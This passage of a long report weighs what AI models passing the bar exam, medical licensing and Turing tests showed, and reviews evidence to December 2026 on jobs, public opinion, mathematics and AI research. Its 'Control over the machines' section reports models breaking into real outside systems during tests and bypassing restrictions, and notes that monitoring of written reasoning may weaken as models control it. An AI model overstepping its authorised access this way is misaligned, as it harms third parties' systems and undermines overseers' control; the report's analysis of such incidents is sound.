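Some claims about the result went further than the examination could support. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, described it as proof that a program can perform complex legal tasks as well as people or better. Ma and Mandal, of a Stanford centre for law and computing, were more cautious. They wrote in *Overcoming Turing* (2023) that the question of what the ability to pass such tests represents, which they called "The Big So What", had not been answered.

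### Ninetieth percentile of whom?

OpenAI also said that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of candidates. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no documentation for this figure in OpenAI's report. The organisation that writes the examination does not publish percentiles, but Illinois used to publish charts for its own very similar examination. Its chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

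Most people who take the bar examination in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4 falls to the 68th percentile. Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are retaking the examination, so Martínez next estimated how GPT-4 would rank among people taking it for the first time. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve, took its centre from official averages and worked out its width from the pass rate in New York. Finally, he compared GPT-4 with first-timers who passed, since they are the ones who become lawyers.

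| GPT-4 compared with | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. About 31% of first-timers score below 270 and fail, and 62% score below GPT-4. So 31% of all first-timers passed but scored below GPT-4. Since 69% passed, GPT-4 beat 31 out of every 69 of them, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which matches a score of 300 and not GPT-4's 298.)

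The right row depends on the question. The ranking is irrelevant to whether GPT-4 reached the standard that states require of new lawyers. It passed by 28 points, and Martínez accepts that the grading would have to be wildly wrong to change that. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes his view that first-timers are the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion. But his case against the February figure is hard to answer, because readers did not take "the top 10%" to mean a ranking among people who had mostly failed once already.

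The gap between the two halves of the examination is more informative than the overall rank, because written answers are closer to a lawyer's daily work than multiple-choice questions are. GPT-4 ranked at only the 15th percentile on the written half among people who passed the examination. This estimate is probably a little low, because Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, and some of those people pass by doing well on multiple choice.

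Errors in the grading could matter more. Official graders follow a detailed marking guide and first practise on a common set of 30 essays until they agree. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's answers had no such guide. They compared its answers with good answers of unknown score published by the state of Maryland, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. Independent lawyers who later marked samples without knowing which were GPT-4's gave scores as high or higher, which is reassuring, although they had no official guide either. If the true score for the written half were nine points lower, GPT-4's rank on that half would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time test takers to the 24th.

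Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half himself and got almost exactly the published result, 75.6%. He then varied the instructions. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when he simply told it to answer the question, and 79.5% when he added worked examples and said that this was a bar examination. Among first-time takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. A person's score also varies from day to day, but better-worded instructions would not raise it by 23 percentile points.

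The progress was still large. By the same method, GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, ranks at the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers, 60 percentiles below GPT-4. But GPT-4 did not improve on every kind of examination. On the writing section of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, it ranked at about the 54th percentile, the same as GPT-3.5. On an advanced school examination in English literature, it ranked between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. Law professors who graded its answers to their own examinations gave it a B in tax and a C– in criminal law.

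### Medical licensing, and results since 2023

In medicine, too, models went from failing to passing within a few months. In December 2022, Google's Med-PaLM, a language model adapted to medical questions, correctly answered about 67% of questions in the style of the US licensing examination, which had a pass mark of around 60%. In February 2023, Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT performed at or near the pass mark on all three parts of the examination without special training in medicine. *Comparing and assessing four AI chatbots' competence in economics* summarises work by Nori and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 exceeded the mark that spring. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in May.

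By 2025, the best models had nearly perfect scores on medical licensing questions and had improved at the kind of essays GPT-4 had done poorly on. That spring, professors at the University of Maryland's law school graded answers by OpenAI's o3 to eight of their final examinations and gave it grades from B to A+. Higher scores on such examinations could then add little evidence that models knew law and medicine, and the dispute was about what else the scores showed.

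### Why the same score means less for a model

The best-known criticism of these results is *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for AI Snake Oil in the week after GPT-4's launch. It raises the possibility that GPT-4 was trained on some of the test questions, but argues that even if it wasn't, there would be a bigger problem, which is that tests designed for people are "meaningless for bots" because models solve the problems in a different way.

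A few hours of questions in a licensing examination can sample only some of what a lawyer has to know, and hardly any of what a lawyer has to do. This works for human candidates because they bring the other abilities with them. A typical candidate for the bar has also spent at least seven years in higher education, as Katz and colleagues mention. Examiners can't assume that the candidate has learned the law, so the examination tests that.

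Examiners check knowledge, which is what a model has most of, and almost everything they take for granted in a human candidate is in doubt with a model. Narayanan and Kapoor note that professional examinations overemphasise subject knowledge and underemphasise practical skill, which is harder to test. This bias favours a model. Martínez adds that GPT-4 has absorbed so much legal text that it is in effect taking a closed-book examination with the book open.

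Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test that is valid for one group of test-takers may not be valid for another. Two experts reached similar conclusions in reports for the OECD. Davis wrote that human tests are based on the assumption that all test-takers share the basic features of human intelligence. Hernández-Orallo concluded that researchers cannot use such tests directly to measure a machine's abilities, though parts of them might be worth adapting.

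Still, "meaningless" is too strong. Answering written questions about the law is part of a lawyer's job, and a model that does it well can be useful for that part. A low score is informative too, since a model that picks the wrong rule of evidence half the time can't safely advise anyone on evidence. But a score doesn't support conclusions about abilities the examination doesn't test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a general reason for caution in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI systems to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, in patterns unlike those we know from people.

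Better tests are possible but expensive. Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, points to a review of AI in law by Kapoor and others, which found that the abilities that would matter most in legal work are the hardest to measure. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a test close to Nilsson's, which would judge a machine by whether it can do useful work as well as a skilled person.

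### Patients and doctors with a chatbot

If the criticism is right, models that do very well on medical questions should sometimes fail when a task needs an ability the questions don't test. Bean and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, tested this in a randomised trial first reported in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

Researchers gave 1,298 members of the British public short descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

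| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had the knowledge, since they named a relevant condition almost every time when they received the full description, but much of it didn't reach users in conversation. Users often left out important symptoms. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition, but alongside others, and users didn't know which to believe. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

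A question in a medical exam gives all the relevant symptoms. In a surgery, the doctor has to extract them from somebody who is worried and doesn't know which ones matter. Other parts of a doctor's training teach and assess this skill, so examiners can leave it out of the written paper. The trial therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Bean and colleagues also found that neither scores on standard medical questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures.

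Even when the models worked alone and had every symptom, they recommended the right course of action only a little more than half the time, so their ability to name an illness was poor evidence that they could judge its urgency.

The trial is a limited guide to the present because it used models from 2024 and participants who were imagining their symptoms. A newer model that asked more questions before answering might do much better.

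Doctors know better than the public which symptoms matter, but they too can have trouble turning a model's high score into better decisions. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only the usual references. So even experts failed to make full use of the model, perhaps because they had made up their minds before asking.

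Other trials did find improvements. In Nairobi, the clinic company Penda Health worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and interrupts only when it detects a possible mistake. Their 2025 study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no clear difference in patient outcomes. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, but the tool's design makes the result plausible, because the clinician questions and examines the patient while the model supplies the medical knowledge that helps it do well in exams.

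### Legal work

In experiments on legal work, the results depend heavily on the model. In 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic tasks, such as drafting a contract or a complaint, and let some of them use GPT-4. Students with access to it worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 had already passed the bar examination, so people who read the headlines might have expected a larger benefit.

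Schwarcz and colleagues published a similar trial of newer tools in 2025. They tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and a commercial program that looks up legal sources. Both improved the quality of the students' work as well as their speed. Students using o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but also handed in more invented material, such as citations to cases that don't exist. Students using the commercial program made about as many such errors as those working without AI.

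This is the best reply to the critics, and it shows that their conclusion held only for a time. Models were of little help with the substance of legal work in 2023 but a real help by 2025. The reply is a weaker defence of the examination as a test. GPT-4 passed before models improved the quality of legal work, and nothing in its score indicated how long that improvement would take or what would bring it about. An examination also would not have exposed the invented cases, which matter far more in a court filing than on a multiple-choice paper, where the examiners write every answer on offer.

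### Hiring of lawyers and doctors

Employers kept recruiting lawyers after March 2023. About 93% of Americans who graduated from law school in 2024 had a job ten months later, the highest rate the National Association for Law Placement had recorded. US hospitals offered new doctors more than 43,000 training posts in the main annual round of 2025, also a record. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected the number of jobs in both professions to grow slightly between 2024 and 2034.

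Hiring had not collapsed by 2025, but these numbers are weak evidence of what the models could do. Large law firms choose many of their recruits about two years before those recruits start work, so the graduates of 2024 had often secured their places before GPT-4 existed or soon after. The number of training posts for doctors depends heavily on public funding. A model that passes the examination still has no licence, and courts hold lawyers responsible for invented cases in the documents they file. A firm could therefore use models for a large share of its research and drafting and still need lawyers to check and sign the work. If models reduce the need for lawyers, the effect might appear first in how many juniors a firm takes on for each partner, which the employment rate of a class recruited in 2022 and 2023 would not show.

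## What changed after the tests were passed

Steady hiring of lawyers and doctors up to 2025 is evidence about only two professions. Earlier writers expected much wider effects, with people speaking of machines as thinking, treating them as persons, losing work to them and perhaps losing control of them. Several of these changes had begun by December 2026, 45 months after GPT-4 passed the bar examination and 21 months after Jones and Bergen first reported that GPT-4.5 had beaten real people in the Turing test. But the largest changes came in 2026, mostly from models much stronger than those that passed the tests.

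The tests would have been a more useful warning if GPT-4.5 had itself transformed an industry, because its success in conversation would have shown people what such a machine could do. If it took a later model, that success was at best a sign that something stronger was coming.

### Whether people say that machines think

Turing forecast that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines as thinking and expect nobody to object. The poll that comes closest to testing this is YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, from July 2026, in which 1,110 US adults said whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Of these, 33% chose better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. The question presupposes that AI thinks, and 87% of respondents gave one of these three answers. Some who answered "worse" may have meant that AI doesn't think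 at all, so the result is better evidence about how people speak, which was the subject of Turing's forecast, than about what they believe.

Of the respondents, 52% also said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and 51% that it thinks better than Joe Biden. Democrats were more likely to say this of Trump, and Republicans of Biden. Many of these answers are presumably insults, but they work as insults only if people find it normal to speak of a machine thinking, which is roughly what Turing predicted.

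So his forecast has largely come true in the United States, about 25 years late. One poll can't show when that happened or which model brought it about. But people also have an old, opposite habit of no longer calling something AI as soon as it works. The AI pioneer John McCarthy complained about this in the 1970s, according to Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025).

Far fewer people think that machines feel anything. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority gave high figures. For 2100, the median rose to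 60% among the public and 70% among the researchers.

Other surveys seem to contradict this. According to TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious*, two-thirds of 300 people in a University of Waterloo study thought that chatbots were conscious in some form. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes what is evidently the same study, by Colombatto and Fleming, more carefully. It reports that a majority of respondents would allow language models *some possibility* of consciousness. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would be counted in that majority without believing that ChatGPT is conscious. The same paper cites another survey in which about 20% of US adults thought that sentient AI already existed. People's answers therefore depend heavily on the question, and also on what they have just heard. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) shows that describing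 the models as companions changes which mental capacities people attribute to them.

Kurzweil had predicted that once a machine passed the test, people would come to accept it as conscious. Dreksler and colleagues did their survey before GPT-4.5 existed, so it can't show whether the model's success changed any minds. But one of their results suggests that belief in machine consciousness may spread. Most of the public thought that a machine would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. The researchers had no such majority for any ability in the survey. If models come to do such work well, people who hold the public's view will have to give it up or conclude that the models have subjective experience.

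### Whether people fear them

Fear of AI is much more common than belief in its feelings. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* describes a poll from early March 2026 in which 52% of US voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Yet 53% of voters in the same poll said AI was not very or not at all useful in their daily lives.

By the autumn, public opinion was hostile. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, 33% saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction, and about two-thirds opposed building new data centres. But a September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development, not stop it.

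This meets half of the standard for an upheaval in public belief. Many people now see AI as dangerous, but opposing a data centre in a poll is far from voting or living differently because of AI. The tests had little to do with the change. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. None of these worries is about a machine passing for a student in a five-minute chat, and the fear of hacking concerns abilities that GPT-4.5 barely had.

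Conversational machines did shape what people mean by AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction.

### Companions and impostors

People can treat a machine as a companion without thinking it has a mind, but some users do attribute minds to companion programs. *AI and Consciousness* points to examples on internet forums about artificial romantic partners. These anecdotes can't show how common such beliefs are.

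Companionship is the use that depends most on the ability the Turing test measures. A companion has to follow a conversation, keep up a character and sound like a person, and GPT-4.5 did all of that when it played an introverted nineteen-year-old. But a companion doesn't have to fool anyone, because its users generally know they are typing to a program and carry on anyway. Critics and defenders of the test had argued about whether a machine could deceive a careful judge, but that question hardly mattered for companionship.

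General use of language models is better documented. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the week before its May survey, up from 52% in early 2025. Some users said a model had given them better advice than family or friends might have. Still, 69% of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated by them. Some of that 22% may not have been manipulated, and other users may have been manipulated too skilfully to notice.

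Few people want to give machines the legal standing of persons. In a June 2026 poll, 77% of US voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, according to The Center Square's *Poll*. Support for eligibility was 21% among voters under 30. Proof that an AI system had feelings might not change the majority's view much. When Dreksler and colleagues asked how people should treat an AI system with subjective experience, both the public and the researchers they surveyed were more willing to give it duties than rights. Strong majorities wanted it to answer for its actions, while civil and political rights such as voting were among the least popular proposals.

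Deception is harder to measure. Jones told UC San Diego that the San Diego experiments should make people much less confident that strangers they meet online are human. His colleague Bergen pointed out that plenty of people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products. The experiments show that a model can impersonate a person, but they don't measure how often people use models that way. Counts of known cases will always be too low, because successful impostors go unnoticed.

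People may also be too sure of their own judgement. In the Fox News poll, 60% of voters felt confident they could tell whether something was AI-generated. Yet the interrogators in San Diego usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human when it used a persona. The comparison is rough, since the voters were probably thinking of pictures and videos as well as text.

One remedy is to make machines identify themselves, and 89% of the voters wanted clear labels on AI-made images, videos and writing. Since 2019 California has banned people from using bots that hide their nature in order to sell something or influence a vote. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Another Californian law, in effect since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to carry a clear notice wherever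 a reasonable user might mistake them for a human. The first two laws were passed before any machine won the three-party game, so at least those two weren't a response to GPT-4.5's success, but all three deal with the ability it demonstrated.

### Jobs and pay

Forecasts of AI's effect on work differ widely. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) quotes two from 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Nothing like Amodei's forecast had happened by mid-2026, but the period it covers runs until 2030.

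The broadest evidence comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, which studied whether the mix of occupations in the United States had changed unusually fast since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Its researchers reasoned in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if chatbots were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most exposed to AI should be losing workers. They found that the mix was broadly stable over 33 months. It was changing slightly faster than in the past, but Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) notes that this began before AI was widespread at work. An occupation's exposure to AI showed no relation to changes in its employment or unemployment. A later Yale analysis still found only a modest effect, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

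Humlum and Vestergaard had more detailed data, from Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots might be expected to affect first, including software developers, journalists and legal professionals. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much pay and hours changed for chatbot users with how much they changed for similar people who didn't use chatbots. If both groups' pay rose by 6%, for example, the estimated effect on pay is zero.

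The estimated effects on pay and hours were all close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%. This was true even for people who used a chatbot every day. Where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided both tools and training, 93% of workers had tried one and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some took on new ones, such as checking what the chatbot had written.

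This is strong evidence about the models of 2023 and 2024, including the one that passed the bar examination, but it ends in December 2024, before GPT-4.5 and later models. The method would also miss any fall in employment that was equal at firms that use chatbots and firms that don't. For example, if chatbots made routine legal research so cheap that every law firm hired fewer juniors, the comparison would show no effect.

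Such an effect might exist among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) updated a study based on payroll records from ADP. It also found no widespread loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

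The 19% is a gap between two groups of occupations, not a fall in employment. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of young people working in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in less exposed ones grew by about 10%. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%, so nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed those they had.

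The Yale result is compatible with this. If workers aged 22 to 25 made up 8% of an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them would reduce its total employment by only about 1.5%, which is hard to see in national statistics.

Whether AI caused the gap is a separate question, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. Some of their evidence supports AI as the cause. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and allow for rising interest rates, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Other evidence weakens the case. The gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Humlum and Vestergaard add a further reason for doubt, because they found a similar decline among young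 workers in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. The American gap has kept growing since 2024, however, and their data can't rule out AI as the explanation for that period. A reviewer for Brookings, in *Research on AI and the labor market*, considers claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems right about the cause, though the gap itself is now fairly well established.

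Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Professional examinations mostly test codified knowledge. If AI turns out to be the cause, then the examination results correctly indicated which part of the labour market would be affected, but not how much or when.

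Customer support is a better place to look for the effects of machine conversation, since talking to strangers is most of the job. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study included it among 11 occupations and found no significant effect in any of them. But their data end in 2024, so they don't cover the effects of later models.

Productivity has followed the same course as pay. Humlum and Vestergaard cite experiments in which chatbots made people much faster at particular tasks. They also cite a 2026 study by Yotzov and others in which firms reported using AI widely but had so far noticed little effect on employment or revenue per worker.

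### Mathematics

In mathematics, machines did go far beyond most people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the change in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company published in November 2026. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year when one of them started to produce groundbreaking results. Staff who had once worked in mathematics and nearby fields watched it resolve question after question that they had long thought about.

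Kurzweil had expected machines to "soar past" human intelligence once they matched it. Pachocki's account appeared 20 months after the first report of GPT-4.5's success, but it doesn't clearly confirm this prediction, because GPT-4.5 didn't make the breakthroughs he described. They began only when OpenAI switched to a much better model.

Pachocki measures "better" by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. To score a model, researchers run it on text that it has not seen, note the probability *p* that it gave to each token that really came next, and compute

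L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would score 0. The formula e^(−L) converts the score back into a typical probability for the right token. The figures below are for OpenAI's own computer code. Those for o3 and GPT-4.5 come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to Pachocki.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Achievement |
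|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0.99 | 37% | The original ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.91 | 40% | Passed the bar examination |
| o3 (2025) | 0.902 | 41% | B to A+ in law school finals |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.876 | 42% | Beat people in the three-party Turing test |
| Later OpenAI model (2026) | about 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open problems in mathematics |

The gap between GPT-4.5 and the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5. So it would be wrong to credit those breakthroughs to the models that passed the tests, or to say that machines already had this ability in 2025 and people failed to notice.

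The table also shows the limits of the measure, since GPT-4.5 has a better score than o3 even though o3 was the more capable model. On an index of general capability that Anthropic uses, o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, because o3 went through much more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. GPT-4.5, the first machine to beat people at Turing's game, was therefore not the most capable model of its year, which fits the evidence that the game rewards a human manner more than ability.

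### The pace of AI research

Improvement has sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4.5's score to 0.76 would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate, but takes about nine months at the later one.

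This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast in general. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the newer model was far more capable. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, which the measure doesn't cover, so the slow early trend makes the recent one look more dramatic. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He doubts this, but OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

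Broader measures of capability give a less dramatic result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on most of its measures at about the time companies began training models to reason at length, but none on a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general indexes show no break in trend to match the one in the loss figures. In early December, METR's researchers hypothesised that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers, which might hide some of the gain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is itself becoming a problem.

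For Good's explosion, the more important question is whether AI is now speeding up AI development. METR examined this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. In November 2026 it concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain. thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and says METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Some of the evidence comes from models Anthropic had not released, so outsiders who looked only at public models could have missed it.

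OpenAI explains its own progress differently. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. The company's use of AI in research has grown. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. This figure measures time rather than results, since an agent can spend a day on something that a good researcher would finish in an hour or would never have attempted.

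Critics think such figures encourage exaggerated forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares popular projections with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the tasks AI completes reliably are much shorter than the projections imply, and that the gap is widening. This is a good argument against assuming that AI will soon manage projects that take people years, but a weaker one against METR's finding, because a research group can speed up a great deal with assistants that handle only short tasks.

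A doubling of the pace, mostly because of AI, would count as a marked acceleration under this report's definition of upheaval. METR's evidence therefore suggests that upheaval had begun in AI research by late 2026, at least inside one company. It had not reached the point Good described, where machines design their successors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI alone could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

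### Control over the machines

Turing had suggested that people might keep machines subordinate by turning off the power at the right moments. OpenAI had no difficulty withdrawing GPT-4.5, the first model to beat people at his imitation game.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had recklessly pursued their tasks despite evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

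In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, most of which bypassed a restriction. One had gone unnoticed for two months. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These incidents are warnings, but none was a lasting loss of control. People discovered what the models had done, and the companies could still cut off the models' access and choose when to build the next model. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can verify the delay. The objection is fair, and it applies to much of the evidence on control, which comes from the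 companies themselves.

Oversight also seems to be getting harder. Researchers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. According to IT之家's summary, Kaplan concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that one of Anthropic's recent models is better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when told to. Pachocki expects today's methods of checking models to become less reliable as loss falls further, and models to become more aware that they are being tested. The record up to December 2026 shows that people kept control, but it would give more assurance about the next generation of models if the methods of checking them were improving as fast as the models.

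### Expectations and outcomes

The last column of the table concerns the models that passed the tests, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and not AI in general.

| Expectation | Outcome by December 2026 | Confidence that the models that passed caused it |
|---|---|---|
| People speak of machines as thinking | Common in the United States by July 2026 | Moderate: chatbots shaped what people mean by AI, but there is no earlier poll for comparison |
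| People accept machines as conscious | A minority view when last measured, in 2024 | Low |
| People see machines as dangerous | 57% of Americans call AI bad for society | Low: the main worries are hacking, jobs and dependence |
| People treat machines as companions | Some do, even as romantic partners; how many is unclear | Moderate to high: fluent conversation is what companions offer |
| Machines pose as people | Proven possible in text; frequency unknown | High for the ability, unknown for its use |
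| Machines take over work | No widespread job loss; a 19% gap for young workers in exposed occupations | Low to moderate: the cause of the gap is in dispute |
| Productivity rises sharply | Large gains on some tasks, little visible effect across firms | Low |
| Machines surpass the best people | Achieved on some open problems in mathematics | Very low: a much stronger successor did it |
| AI speeds up AI research | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, by METR's estimate | Low: the speed-up dates from late 2025 onwards |
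| People lose control of machines | Break-ins during tests, but no lasting loss of control | Very low: later models were responsible |

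## Does passing these tests show general intelligence?

If the models that passed the tests lacked general intelligence, that would help explain why later models brought most of the large changes of 2026. They may well have lacked it, because each test had a weakness. Interrogators made small talk, developers trained models on pronoun questions, and examiners left out whatever they could take for granted in a person. But a trick that works in small talk won't help with geometry, and neither skill is much use in a video game. The best evidence for step 2 would therefore be a single system that passes several quite different tests.

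### Four tests for one system

In January 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus asked its users when such a system would appear. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* defined an AGI as one software system that could do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on Turing's game;
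- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT (a score of 600 in 2016), working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

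The system also had to be "unified", which meant, for example, that it could explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. Without this rule, a chatbot, a pronoun solver and a game-playing program could have qualified if somebody had put them behind a single interface. Metaculus would accept a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers as proof. If people disagreed, the question's author and two AI experts he chose would vote.

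| Criterion | Best evidence | On whose word | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 won 73% of five-minute games, GPT-5 59% of fifteen-minute games | Jones and Bergen | Disputed |
| Winograd schemas | T5 scored 91.3% on WinoGrande after fine-tuning, GPT-4 87.5% without it | Kocijan and colleagues; Gevers and colleagues | By a specialised model, and very probably by newer general ones |
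| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in 2023 | OpenAI | On the score, yes |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | No accepted demonstration | – | Not shown |

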